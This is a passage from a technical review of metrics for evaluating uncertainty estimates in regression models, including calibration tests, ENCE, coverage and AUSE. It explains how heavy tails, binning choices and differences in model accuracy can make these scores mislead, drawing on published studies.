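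Kuleshov and colleagues also use the curve to correct a model's uncertainties. If only 80 of 100 observed values fall below the model's 95% point, they relabel that point as the 80% point. They learn how to relabel every point from a separate set of data. This lowered the calibration error of a Bayesian neural network on all eight small benchmark data sets they tested, for example from 0.205 to 0.017 on a data set about cars. For Bayesian linear regression, the error fell on six data sets and rose slightly on two.

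If a method supplies only a prediction and a σ, the evaluator has to assume a shape for the errors before drawing the curve. A curve off the diagonal may then mean that σ is wrong or that the shape is. A test based on z-scores avoids this assumption. The z-score divides each error by its σ, with the sign kept:

z = (y − F(x)) / σ

If σ is the standard deviation of the error and the predictions are unbiased, the average of z² should be 1, whatever the shape of the error distribution. (Physicists call z-scores pulls.) In the example, the average is 20.4 for method A and 4.6 for method B, so both sets of uncertainties are too small by this test. A is now the worse method, because the error of 10 with σ = 1 contributes 100 of the total of 102.

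A cruder test compares the mean squared error with the mean of σ². For both methods, the mean squared error is 26 and the mean of σ² is 11. The comparison does not depend on which σ belongs to which error, so it cannot distinguish A from B.

The target variance of 1 for z needs a correction when σ is estimated from a few networks. Pernot gives the expected variance as (n − 1)/(n − 3) when both the error and σ come from n normally distributed values. This is 2 for an ensemble of five networks and 1.12 for 20 dropout passes. Judged against a target of 1, correct uncertainties from a five-network ensemble would look far too small.

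### Passing the test without information

A constant σ can pass a test of average calibration. In the example, assigning σ = √26, about 5.1, to all five points makes the average of z² exactly 1. Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their curve, since a forecaster who ignores the inputs and always predicts the overall distribution of y is perfectly calibrated. They therefore also report sharpness, as the average variance of the predicted distributions.

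Uncertainties that vary can pass too, even if the variation is unrelated to the errors. Pernot built a synthetic data set of 5,000 points in which σ grows with the true value and the errors follow σ correctly. In his Case C, he shuffled the uncertainties among the points. Shuffling changes neither the variance of the errors nor the mean of σ², so their ratio was still 0.98, close to the ideal 1. But the variance of the z-scores was 53.8, because many small uncertainties were now paired with large errors.

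The z-scores revealed the problem in that case but not in Case B. There, Pernot replaced the original uncertainties with nearly the same σ at every point, varying randomly by about 10%. Case B passed both tests, at 0.97 and 1.02, because in an average over the whole test set, uncertainties that are too large at some points can offset those that are too small at others.

In *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) used this to object to the calibration curve. In their synthetic problem, the true standard deviation varied with the input between 0.1 and 1. They replaced the model's σ with random numbers between 1 and 10, then applied the repair from Kuleshov and colleagues using 6,000 separate points. The curve followed the diagonal almost perfectly, although the uncertainties had nothing to do with the errors. They also gave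 an exact example in which a predicted distribution with a random scale satisfies the definition of calibration at every level.

The objection to using the curve as a test is sound. But the repair does no such harm when the original uncertainties are informative. Levi and colleagues found that the repair worked about as well as their own method on real images.

### Calibration within groups

The remedy is to demand calibration within groups of test points as well as overall, which statisticians call conditional calibration. Levi and colleagues group by σ. Among all points with the same predicted σ, they require the mean squared error to equal σ². In practice, they sort the points by σ and divide them into bins of equal size. In each bin, they compare the RMSE with the root of the mean σ², called RMV for root mean variance. The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) averages the relative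 gaps over B bins:

ENCE = (1/B) Σ |RMVⱼ − RMSEⱼ| / RMVⱼ

They tried it on an object detector, a network that draws boxes around cars, people and other objects in photographs. The network was trained on one image collection, then calibrated and tested on another, KITTI, which contains road scenes. The test set had about 37,000 objects. For the horizontal position of the box, multiplying every σ by one factor reduced the ENCE from 16.5% to 8.3%, while repairing the σs with a calibration curve reduced it to 6.0%. For the width, the single factor did better, reducing the ENCE from 24.4% to 8.4%, while the calibration curve reduced it to 12.6%. The factors were between 1.1 and 1.2, so the detector had been moderately overconfident.

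A constant σ of the right size still scores an ENCE of 0, so Levi and colleagues add the coefficient of variation of σ (its standard deviation divided by its mean) and want it to be high. This coefficient is useful only alongside ENCE, because random uncertainties can vary by any amount.

The ENCE also depends on the number of bins. In the five-point example, both methods score 0.54 with a single bin, but with one point per bin, A scores 2.06 and B scores 1.12. Even on large test sets with correct uncertainties, the RMSE in each bin fluctuates by chance, and the ENCE adds up these fluctuations regardless of sign. Pernot's *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (2023) shows that for well-calibrated data the score grows with the square root of the number of bins. For normal errors, a short calculation gives an expected value of about 0.56 √(B/N) for B bins and N test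 points. With 5,000 test points, perfect uncertainties score about 0.025 with 10 bins and 0.05 with 40.

Two ENCE values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same binning, and no fixed value separates a pass from a fail. Pernot proposes computing the ENCE for several numbers of bins B, fitting a straight line against √B and checking whether the intercept is zero within its statistical error. In *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression and its impact on calibration* (2023), he advises keeping at least 30 points in each bin for this test.

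Checking calibration within groups of similar σ is not enough, because users rarely think in terms of σ. A chemist wants to know whether the uncertainties are right for a particular kind of molecule. Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, uses the word consistency for calibration within groups of similar σ, and adaptivity for calibration within groups of similar inputs. His example is a neural network that predicts the energy needed to break a molecule into atoms. On 13,885 test molecules from the QM9 collection, the average of z² was 0.96, so the uncertainties looked fine overall.

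He then sorted the molecules into 100 bins and counted the bins in which a 95% confidence interval for the average of z² included 1. For correct uncertainties, that should happen in about 95 of them. It happened in 86 when he sorted by σ, which he considers slightly short of the goal, but in only 60 when he sorted by molecular mass and 62 when he sorted by the share of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen. For molecules lighter than 120 daltons, the uncertainties were about 1.4 times too large, which could not have been found from the errors and uncertainties alone.

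Such tests need a lot of data. Pernot recommends at least 100 points per bin for usable confidence intervals on the average of z², and up to 1,000 if the z-scores include many extreme values. He suggests counting valid bins only when the test set has more than 10,000 points. With a few hundred points, an evaluator can compare perhaps two or three groups and should choose them for their practical importance.

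The evaluator also has to choose the right way to sort the inputs, and one obvious way is by whether they resemble the training data. In the toy comparison from *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, none of the four methods gave fully reliable uncertainties when the model had to extrapolate.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A few enormous values can distort a statistic that averages squares. Real test sets often have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values occur much more often than under a normal distribution. *Multi-Task Deep Learning for Surface Metrology* (2025), a study of networks for surface measurements, reports the excess kurtosis of the errors, a measure of tail weight that is 0 for a normal distribution. It was about 34 for two measures of roughness and 176 for a third quantity.

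*Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (Pernot, 2024) examined how heavy tails affect the two tests of average calibration, one comparing RMSE with RMV and the other using the average of z². Both tests follow from the same assumption about errors, so they should agree. They disagreed on five of nine published data sets from chemistry and materials science whose creators had already calibrated the uncertainties. On 33 other data sets of materials properties, they agreed on only 14.

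Much of the disagreement between the two tests came from the uncertainties. A few very large values of σ can dominate the mean of σ² but barely affect the mean of z², because a large σ makes z small. When Pernot removed the 5% of points with the largest σ, the two tests agreed much more closely on three of the nine data sets. On two others, the errors themselves caused the problem, and neither test was reliable.

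He also simulated data sets of 5,000 points with correct uncertainties, so a sound test at the 95% level should accept about 95% of them. When only the uncertainties had heavy tails, the z-score test did so even in the most extreme case, but the comparison of RMSE with RMV accepted fewer than 80%. When the errors had very heavy tails relative to σ, both tests accepted only about 65%. The main cause was the confidence intervals, which Pernot computed by bootstrapping, that is, by drawing new samples from the test set to estimate how much a result might vary. If the test set contains too few of the rare extreme errors, bootstrapping cannot add the missing ones, and the interval is too narrow.

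Heavy tails can also make a test too lenient. In one of the 33 data sets, on the elastic properties of materials, five outlying errors raised the average of z² to about 820, but the confidence interval was so wide that the data set still passed.

The ENCE has the same problem. Grouping by σ puts the few huge uncertainties in their own bin, so they don't affect the other bins, but extreme errors can occur in any bin. Pernot expects the problem to also affect methods that use these averages to correct σ.

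Coverage is less sensitive to extreme errors because each point counts only as a hit or a miss. If the error of 10 in the example were 100, method A's coverage would stay at 80%, while its average z² would rise from 20 to 2,000. Coverage shares a drawback with percentile trimming, which is that it treats a slight miss the same as a very large one.

Turning σ into an interval normally requires knowing the shape of the error distribution. Pernot's follow-up paper, *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (2024), found an exception at the 95% level. The z-scores in nearly all of the 33 data sets closely followed Student's t-distributions, whose tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom, ν, decrease. If these distributions are rescaled to a variance of 1, the interval ±1.96 contains between 94.5% and 95.5% of the values for every ν above 3. An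 evaluator can therefore use about ±2σ as a 95% interval without estimating how heavy the tails are.

The rule works because heavier tails with the same variance move values both towards the centre and far out. These two effects almost cancel near ±2σ but not at ±σ or ±3σ, so the rule does not extend to those intervals. The coverage of ±σ intervals was above its 67% target in all 33 data sets.

Pernot decides whether a data set meets the condition by measuring how skewed the distribution of z² is, based on the gap between its mean and median. This ruled out 10 of the 33 data sets for the coverage test, compared with 16 for the z-score test. He describes the six additional data sets as a gain of 20%, which is roughly their share of all 33, but they are an increase of about a third over the 17 that the z-score test could handle. Of the 23 testable data sets, 18 passed. The other five had slightly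 too much coverage, at most 97%, which few users would mind.

### When calibration scores disagree

With so many scores available, a researcher could pick the one that makes a method look best. Wibbeke and colleagues investigated how far this is possible. They trained deep ensembles of five networks on 16 real and 10 synthetic data sets and computed 13 measures for each, including coverage, the interval score, the CWC, the calibration error and the ENCE. They left out Spearman's coefficient, citing criticism of it by Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues.

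They first ranked the data sets by each measure and correlated the rankings. The measures fell into two groups. One contained the interval score and other proper scoring rules, along with the RMSE and sharpness. The other contained the calibration error, the ENCE and two similar measures that use levels or bins. On the real data, the two groups gave partly opposite rankings.

This is weaker evidence of conflict than it appears. The first group includes the RMSE, which does not involve uncertainty, so the measures in it evidently follow the size of the errors. Several of them are also in the units of the target. Unless all targets are put on a common scale, a data set measured in thousands will rank as worse than one measured in fractions, however good its uncertainties are. Wibbeke and colleagues divided each measure by its average over the data sets, but this does not change the order.

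Their test of recalibration is more convincing, because it compares each model with itself. They applied four methods for correcting uncertainties to the real data sets and counted any change of more than 3%. For nearly every combination of data set and method, at least one measure improved while another got worse. Researchers who reported only the measures that improved could therefore present almost any correction as a success. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) found a milder conflict. On eight benchmark data sets, a correction that improved calibration above a chosen threshold did not improve scores on both of the study's proper scoring rules for every type of training.

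To find out which measures to trust, Wibbeke and colleagues generated predictions with known, correct uncertainties and then spoiled them in four ways:

1. They multiplied every σ by 0.9.
2. They multiplied σ by factors ranging from 0.9 to 1.1.
3. They multiplied every prediction by 0.9.
4. They multiplied the predictions by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and σ by factors from 1.1 to 0.9.

A measure succeeded if it got worse by at least 3%. The ENCE and the CWC succeeded most reliably. The proper scoring rules mostly failed, apart from the negative log-likelihood, which a later section covers. Wibbeke and colleagues call the CWC the most reliable measure but recommend the ENCE for general use, because it measures calibration in many bins and, in their view, has no settings to choose.

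The 3% threshold favours these two measures. The ENCE is close to 0 for correct uncertainties, so even a small deterioration is a large percentage increase. With normal errors and 100 points per bin, multiplying every σ by 0.9 about doubles the ENCE, from 0.06 to 0.12. The same change raises the expected interval score at the 95% level by only about 2%, because most of that score is the width that even perfect intervals need. The interval score did get worse, but by less than the threshold.

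The third way of spoiling the data is questionable for another reason. The artificial predictions were the true value y plus random noise with standard deviation σ. Multiplying them by 0.9 introduces a bias of 0.1y, but it also removes a tenth of the noise. The expected squared error changes from σ² to 0.81σ² + 0.01y², which is lower wherever y is within about 4.4σ of zero. Wibbeke and colleagues treat an improved score from a proper scoring rule as a mistake in this test, but on some of the data sets the predictions may really have become better.

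The method used to generate σ probably also helped the winning measures. It adds a random number to a base value and replaces any negative result with a tiny constant. On data sets whose targets span hundreds of units or more, it does this replacement for about one point in six. The predictions for these points are almost exactly right before they are spoiled, but afterwards they can be wrong by as much as a tenth of y while σ is still close to 0. Any measure that divides by σ then rises enormously, and coverage drops sharply. Real models can produce tiny uncertainties too, but success on such points is weak evidence that a measure can detect ordinary miscalibration.

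None of the four tests made all the uncertainties too large, which is where the CWC is weakest. Its penalty doubles the score as soon as coverage drops below the nominal level, and correct 95% intervals fall below 95% coverage in about half of all test sets by chance. With 1,000 points, a typical shortfall of 0.7 percentage points multiplies the score by 2.4. Widening every interval by 10% would then remove the penalty and improve the score, even though the original intervals were correct.

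The CWC also takes its best value, 0, when every interval has zero width, as Wibbeke and colleagues note themselves. This happens because the penalty multiplies the width. With the usual settings, very narrow intervals score badly, because the penalty reaches about 4 × 10²⁰ when coverage is zero. But a network that reported zero uncertainty for every prediction would score better than any network whose intervals had some width. Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of "Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts"*, had already examined the CWC's use for wind power forecasts, and Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014), in *Closure to the Discussion of "Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts"*, replied to concerns about whether it is suitable for evaluating intervals.

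The ENCE is better supported, with reservations. Its result can depend on the number of bins, but Wibbeke and colleagues used 10 and saw no substantial change with 7 or 15, which is reassuring for comparisons that keep the number fixed. However, the ENCE favors a constant σ, and heavy-tailed errors can distort it. It also tended to rank the models in the opposite order from the other measures on the noise-free synthetic data. It is a reasonable check of whether one model's σ has the right size across its range if the test set has at least the 500 to 1,000 points that Wibbeke and colleagues recommend and the report states the number of bins and how much σ varies.

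The interval score is safer than the CWC for comparing intervals from several methods at one chosen level. Like the CWC, it combines coverage and width, but it does not jump at the nominal level or reward intervals of zero width. Reporting the coverage and mean width next to it lets readers see whether a poor score comes from overly wide intervals or from observed values that lie outside them.

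## How a ranking score can prefer the worse model

Ranking scores compare a model's uncertainties with its own errors. A score can therefore improve either because the uncertainties become more informative or because the errors become easier to rank. Percentile trimming reversed the order of methods A and B by leaving out an error, but the order can also reverse when every test point is included.

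### Large errors that are easy to rank

The clearest example comes from the multimodal data of Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues, where each observation follows one of two curves at random, 0.5 + cos(2πx) or 0.5 − cos(2πx), plus noise of standard deviation 0.05. A deep ensemble's training loss is lowest if it predicts the midpoint, 0.5, everywhere. The observed value then lies about |cos(2πx)| away from the prediction, whichever curve it came from. The standard deviation around the midpoint is

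σ = √(cos²(2πx) + 0.05²)

For most inputs, the error is close to +σ or −σ. This is the only case in which correct uncertainties rank errors almost perfectly. An approximate calculation from these formulas gives an AUSE of 0.007, the same as the trained ensemble's score.

| Model | AUSE | Calibration error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.81 |
| Energy-based model | 0.582 | 0.002 | −0.65 |
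| True distribution | 0.518 | below 0.001 | −0.79 |

AUSE ranks the ensemble far ahead of the distribution that generated the data. NLL, which is lower when a model gives the observed values a higher density, ranks the ensemble last. The ensemble's NLL is 1.60 higher than the true distribution's, so it gave the observed values about a fifth of the density that the true distribution did, on geometric average. The ensemble predicts 0.5, which hardly ever occurs except where the curves cross. A robot that can pass a pillar on the left or right has the same problem, because the average of the two routes runs into the pillar.

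Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues interpret the low AUSE as good detection of the places where the ensemble fails to predict both curves. This interpretation is fair, since σ does indicate how far off the midpoint will be. They add that NLL and the calibration error instead measure how well the predicted distribution captures the data.

The comparison is less direct than it appears in the table, though. AUSE needs a single prediction and a single σ, and several such pairs can be computed from one distribution. The true distribution has a mean of 0.5 and the standard deviation given by the formula above, and this pair would also score about 0.007. The reported 0.518 must come from a different pair, probably one that uses the most probable value as the prediction, as the energy-based model does. That value lies on one of the two curves, so about half of the observations fall on the other curve,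 up to 2 units away, and the height of the density's peak doesn't indicate which ones. If so, the AUSE scores compare two ways of summarizing a distribution rather than two distributions.

The practical remedy is to derive the prediction and σ the same way for every model and report the method. A histogram of the z-scores is also an easy way to spot the problem. It is bell-shaped for normally distributed errors, but for the ensemble here it has two peaks, near −1 and +1.

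An ordinary bias can have the same effect. If a network's predictions are too low by an amount that grows with the input, a σ that copies this amount ranks the errors very well. But adding the missing amount to the predictions would correct them. Averaging the signed errors within groups of similar σ is a useful check, because an average far from zero points to a correctable mistake. On the two-curve data this average is zero, and no correction of the point prediction is available.

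### A score that improves as the images get worse

Dividing AUSE by the mean error reversed a trend in the stereo experiment of Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues. They trained the network on clean computer-generated scenes and added noise to both camera views at test time. The last column of the table shows AUSE multiplied by the mean error, which undoes the division.

| Noise scale | Mean error (pixels) | Points off by more than 1 pixel | AUSE | Undivided gap (pixels) |
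|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 9.4% | 0.159 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 11.0% | 0.161 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 1.85 | 15.9% | 0.128 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 2.81 | 22.5% | 0.113 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 4.01 | 29.8% | 0.103 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 5.50 | 37.3% | 0.099 | 0.54 |

The mean error grew 5.4-fold, but the gap grew only 3.4-fold. Ilg and colleagues scaled the errors to make experiments comparable, but here the scaling hides how much worse the predictions became.

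Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues conclude from this result that the network's training loss, called hinge-Wasserstein, lets it quantify uncertainty even under noise. This is partly supported. Relative to the total error, σ sorted the pixels better on noisy images, and a robot with a failing camera needs warnings that stay informative. But the result does not mean that the robot can rely on the noisy predictions as much as on the clean ones.

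Part of the improvement may also come from how the errors were distributed over the pixels. If a few pixels cause nearly all of the error, a random order does very badly against the oracle, and if many pixels are wrong, it does less badly. In the simplest case, a share p of the pixels has the same error and the rest have none. A random order then has an AUSE of

−((1 − p)/p) · ln(1 − p)

If we treat all pixels that are off by more than one pixel as equally wrong, a random ranking has an AUSE of 0.95 for p = 9.4% and 0.78 for p = 37.3%. As a share of these values, the network's AUSE falls from 17% to 13%. That is an improvement of about a quarter, compared with 38% for AUSE itself. The correction is only rough because the real errors vary in size.

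*Image Fidelity is Not Field Fidelity* makes this correction by dividing AUSE by the AUSE of a random ranking. The result is 0 for a perfect order, 1 for a random order and above 1 for an order worse than random. Method A scores 1.87 and method B 0.67. Dividing removes the effect of overall error size, but the score still doesn't show that the predictions got worse. A comparison across noise levels therefore also needs the unnormalized curves, in pixels.

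The calibration error, which scores the size of the uncertainties, would not have revealed the problem either. It fell from 0.266 to 0.169 as the noise grew. One possible reason is that the uncertainties were too wide on the clean images, so they fit the larger errors on noisy images better. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues do describe a lack of sharpness as a side effect of the hinge-Wasserstein loss. Of the uncertainty scores in the experiment, only NLL clearly got worse, rising from 0.0005 to 0.0012.

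### When a trivial ranking does almost as well

A good AUSE can also come from information that was available without estimating uncertainty. In Gallant and Wilson's river-flow study, each of the ten networks takes a year of daily temperatures and precipitation, plus fixed facts about the catchment, such as its area and slope. It predicts a single number, the day's flow. The test period, from 2013 to 2022, contains about 878,000 catchment-days.

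Gallant and Wilson removed days from the test set in order of the networks' disagreement, then repeated this in order of predicted flow. The table gives the RMSE on the remaining days as a share of the RMSE on the full set.

| Days removed | By disagreement | By predicted flow | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.294 | 0.351 | 0.139 |
| 30% | 0.129 | 0.157 | 0.052 |
| 50% | 0.075 | 0.085 | 0.025 |
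| 70% | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.011 |
| 90% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.003 |

A random order leaves the RMSE near 1 throughout. Ordering by disagreement achieves about 93% of the possible improvement over a random order, and ordering by predicted flow achieves about 91%, as estimated from the published curves at steps of 10%. Most days have low flows and small errors, while a few days have high flows and very large errors, so any quantity that rises with the flow sorts the errors well.

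This near-tie makes an AUSE of 0.071 weak evidence for the ensemble. The disagreement may still be a good uncertainty estimate, since a correct σ for river flow should also rise with the flow.

The ensemble's advantage is clearer when flow varies less. Among the tenth of days with the highest observed flows in each catchment, the ensemble's disagreement achieves about 75% of the possible improvement and predicted flow achieves about 66%. Both do worse than on the full set, but the gap between them is wider.

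Ranking the days separately for each catchment also makes the task harder. The AUSE for individual catchments ranged from 0.024 to 0.470, and in about nine out of ten it was worse than the pooled 0.071. This suggests that the pooled score is good largely because of differences between rivers. For example, suppose that a stream has errors of 1 and 2 with uncertainties of 2 and 1, and a large river has errors of 10 and 20 with uncertainties of 20 and 10. The order within each is reversed, yet ranking all four days together gives an AUSE of 0.13, compared with 0.54 for a random order.

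None of these rankings shows that the uncertainties were too small. As described earlier, the errors were more spread out than the disagreement implied, by a factor that grew with the flow. When Gallant and Wilson group the days by predicted flow, the factor rises from 2.1 in the lowest tenth to between 4.0 and 4.4 in the top four tenths. When they select days by observed flow, which inflates the factor, it is 5.7 above the 90th percentile of the training period, 10.4 above the 99th, and 18 above the historical maximum.

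Some of the shortfall is expected. The networks do not predict noise, so their disagreement should be smaller than the errors even if the ensemble is otherwise ideal. Gauges are also less reliable in floods, though typical measurement errors of 10% to 20% at high flows cannot explain why the factor grows so rapidly. Gallant and Wilson therefore put more weight on the factor's growth than on its level.

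They estimate that the spread of the errors grows as the disagreement to the power of 1.30, so when the disagreement doubles, the spread becomes about 2.5 times as large. A single multiplier can't correct this, because the correction would have to depend on the flow. If that correction left the order of the days unchanged, AUSE would stay the same.

AUSE also can't be used to find the catchments where the uncertainties are the right size. In the tenth of catchments with the best AUSE, the errors were typically 3.5 times as large as the disagreement implied, compared with 2.5 times in the tenth with the worst. The correlation between AUSE and this ratio was weak (Spearman's coefficient was −0.23), but catchments with better AUSE tended to have uncertainties that understated the errors more.

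A paper that reports AUSE should therefore include at least one proxy baseline, a ranking by a quantity that takes almost no computation. The predicted value is the obvious choice for flows and distances, and the number of atoms could serve for molecules. If σ barely beats the proxy, ranking the points by σ within narrow groups of similar predicted values shows whether σ adds anything. Moukari and colleagues did something similar when they scored depth uncertainties in 0.1-metre bands. The pooled score is still needed, because ranking only within groups can hide a failure to identify a group with large errors.

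### Comparing models that make different errors

The comparisons so far have mostly concerned one set of predictions at a time. Papers often also compare the AUSE of two networks that make different predictions. Researchers who study classifiers have criticized the equivalent practice for years.

A common score for a classifier's uncertainty is the AUC, the probability that a wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a right one. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) points out that which answers are wrong depends on the classifier. Comparing the AUCs of two classifiers with different answers is therefore like testing them on two different data sets, and the one with the easier data may score better.

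Their results on 455 trivia questions contain an example. The language model Qwen3.5 9B answered 25% of the questions wrongly, and the probability that it assigned to its own answers had an AUC of 0.92. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only 6% wrongly but had an AUC of 0.86. Someone choosing by AUC would pick the model with four times as many errors. (The second AUC rests on only about 29 wrong answers, so the difference in AUC itself is imprecise.)

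*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) had made the same objection, that each model is scored on a different problem of telling right answers from wrong ones, because models make different mistakes. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) raised it for a related score, the area under the precision–recall curve, which can rise either because a model detects its mistakes better or because it makes more of them.

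Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, demonstrated the effect by deliberately making a classifier's results worse. They trained a network to recognize objects in small photographs and tested it on 10,000 images. They then marked 20, 100 or 300 of the correct answers with the lowest confidence as wrong and left everything else unchanged. The altered versions are never more accurate than the original, however many uncertain answers a user discards.

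| Added errors | Accuracy | AUC | Area under risk–coverage curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 93.7% | 0.438 |
| 20 | 95.1% | 94.2% | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.3% | 95.8% | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.3% | 98.1% | 0.605 |

The AUC improves with every step because all the new errors are answers to which the network had already given low confidence. Ding and colleagues warn that such scores implicitly encourage researchers to make their models less accurate. They recommend the area under the risk–coverage curve, which ranks the four versions correctly.

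The argument also applies to regression, even though predictions there aren't simply right or wrong, because the oracle's curve and the average error in AUSE both come from the model's own errors. The five test points are enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose a second network makes the same predictions, except that its error at the fifth point is 100 instead of 10.

| Score with method B's uncertainties | Fifth error 10 | Fifth error 100 |
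|---|---|---|
| MAE | 4 | 22 |
| Spearman's coefficient | 0 | 0 |
| AUSE | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| AUSE without division by the MAE | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Average height of the sparsification curve | 3.4 | 7.0 |

The second network is worse at one point and no better at any other. AUSE gives it the better score, while Spearman's coefficient and the undivided AUSE score the two networks equally. Only the average height of the sparsification curve, which is the area under the risk–coverage curve for regression, gets worse as it should. Subtracting the oracle's area removes this difference. Ding and colleagues criticize E-AURC, a score for classifiers, for likewise subtracting the best possible area.

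Xiang and colleagues found that AUSE followed accuracy for networks that estimate distance from single photographs. They compared one of their own networks with a competing method, LDU, on outdoor road scenes (KITTI) and indoor scenes (NYU). The last column shows AUSE divided by the RMSE, but they used the undivided AUSE.

| Network and data | RMSE (metres) | Spearman | AUSE | AUSE / RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
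| LDU, KITTI | 3.08 | 0.67 | 0.326 | 0.106 |
| Xiang and colleagues, KITTI | 2.55 | 0.68 | 0.235 | 0.092 |
| LDU, NYU | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.126 | 0.313 |
| Xiang and colleagues, NYU | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.153 | 0.319 |

Spearman's coefficient is nearly the same for both networks on each data set, but the undivided AUSE is better for whichever network is more accurate. The undivided AUSE is also better indoors, while Spearman's coefficient is better outdoors. Dividing AUSE by the RMSE removes most of the disagreement. The two networks' values become almost equal indoors, the difference between them outdoors shrinks from 28% to 13%, and both networks score better outdoors. Dividing by the RMSE gave misleading results in the stereo experiment but helps here, so neither version of AUSE is reliable for comparing models.

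Xiang and colleagues recommend Spearman's coefficient for comparing models of different accuracy. The coefficient ignores the overall size of the errors, but it still depends on each model's own errors, so the objection by Estienne and colleagues applies to it too. The higher coefficients outdoors may partly reflect the wider range of distances in road scenes, which gives σ more variation to track, as high water did in the river data.

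Small differences between models can also change AUSE a lot. On the artificial data with a gap in the training inputs, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues found that the ensemble and the energy-based model predicted similar-looking distributions, yet their AUSE values were 0.60 and 1.39, respectively. They trace the difference to a slight bend in the energy-based model's predictions inside the gap and question how stable AUSE is. The energy-based model had a slightly better NLL, at 31.2 against 36.4, though both values are far worse than the true distribution's −1.6. The difference in AUSE may instead reflect a real fault, because the largest errors are in the gap, where a small change in σ can affect whether points count as trusted or suspect.

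### Holding the predictions constant

The cleanest way to compare uncertainties is to fix one set of predictions and use each method to estimate σ for them. Any difference in score can then only come from the order of the uncertainties. *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* does this for much of its comparison, applying several methods to one trained depth network at a time without changing the predicted depths. Dropout and ensembles don't fit neatly into this design because they normally replace the prediction with an average of their own.

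Mi and colleagues found a way around this by scoring the same dropout uncertainties twice. One version measured errors from the original network's output, and the other measured them from the average of the dropout passes. The study also included a cheaper method that adds dropout to a finished network only at test time and always keeps the original output. For one image-sharpening network, with eight passes each, the correlations between uncertainty and error were:

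| Source of σ | Prediction | Whole images | Patches | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout at test time only | Original output | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Dropout in training and testing | Original output | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Dropout in training and testing | Average of passes | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

For whole images, training with dropout looks clearly better when its own average is used as the prediction, but the lead nearly disappears with the original output. The whole-image figures are imprecise because the test set, Set14, contains only 14 images. The choice of prediction mattered less for patches and pixels, and it made almost no difference on depth estimation. Still, anyone who compared only the first and last rows would have credited the uncertainties with an improvement that came mostly from the predictions.

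Holding the predictions fixed leaves out a real benefit of ensembles. Their average is often more accurate than a single network, and a user gets the prediction and the uncertainty together. To choose between complete systems, a user can therefore compare their sparsification curves in the units of the error, without subtracting an oracle curve. If one system's curve is lower at every share of discarded points, that system is the better choice for anyone who discards the uncertain ones. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how many predictions the user can do without. The area under such a curve depends heavily on accuracy, so it is a poor measure of σ alone, and it still doesn't show whether σ has the right size.

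*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* describes a case where a ranking score can be used to compare different models. If the task is to detect inputs from a foreign source, such as indoor photographs given to a network for road scenes, the correct labels do not depend on the models' predictions. The same holds for regression if evaluators score σ by whether it flags the foreign inputs rather than by the errors on them.

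### Training and tuning for the score

Once a ranking score is used to choose between methods, researchers have a reason to optimize it. In the five-point example, raising every prediction by 20 times its σ would give a perfect score. Method B's absolute errors would become 80, 60, 40, 20 and 100, plus or minus the original errors, which is the same order as its uncertainties of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 5. AUSE would fall to 0 and Spearman's coefficient would rise to 1, while the MAE would rise from 4 to about 60. Method A would also get perfect scores.

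Also multiplying every σ by 20 would bring the average squared z-score close to 1, so the uncertainties would pass that calibration test. A check for bias would still reveal the shifts, unless they went up and down at random. But the average height of method B's sparsification curve would rise from 3.4 to about 40.

Nobody would publish such a method, but a milder version of the trade-off exists. *Modeling uncertainty for Gaussian Splatting* presents a program that builds a 3D scene from photographs and renders it from new viewpoints, with an uncertainty for each pixel. The researchers trained the method with and without AUSE in the loss and compared the results.

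| | AUSE (RMSE) | Image accuracy (PSNR, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AUSE in the loss | 0.0291 | 26.65 dB |
| With AUSE in the loss | 0.0147 | 24.20 dB |

AUSE fell by half, but the images became less accurate, with a drop of 2.45 decibels that corresponds to about 76% more squared error. Two measures of how similar the images look to the real ones also got worse. The researchers report these losses and describe the weight of the AUSE term as a setting that users can adjust for their own purposes.

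However, the extra term put the method first on AUSE; without it, four of the five competitors would have scored better. The method came second on the version of AUSE based on absolute errors, which was not part of the training loss. Its images were still more accurate than any competitor's, so a bad model did not win here. But the result shows that training can lower AUSE while making the predictions less accurate, and that a score used in training is no longer an independent test.

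Xiang and colleagues took a precaution against this. Their loss compares random pairs of pixels and adds a penalty if the uncertainties differ by less than the errors do. This term treats the errors as fixed numbers, so training cannot reduce the penalty by changing them directly. On KITTI, the term lowered AUSE from 0.62 to 0.34 and raised Spearman's coefficient from 0.59 to 0.69, while the RMSE stayed about the same, at 3.41 metres compared with 3.45 without the term. The protection is incomplete in principle, because the network computes depth and uncertainty from the same internal values and a change to one can affect the other, but it seems to have been enough in this experiment.

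Yu and colleagues removed the risk by freezing the main network and training a second one on its errors, so the predictions could not change. With this method, a high ranking score is a legitimate success, provided that the test data was not used in training.

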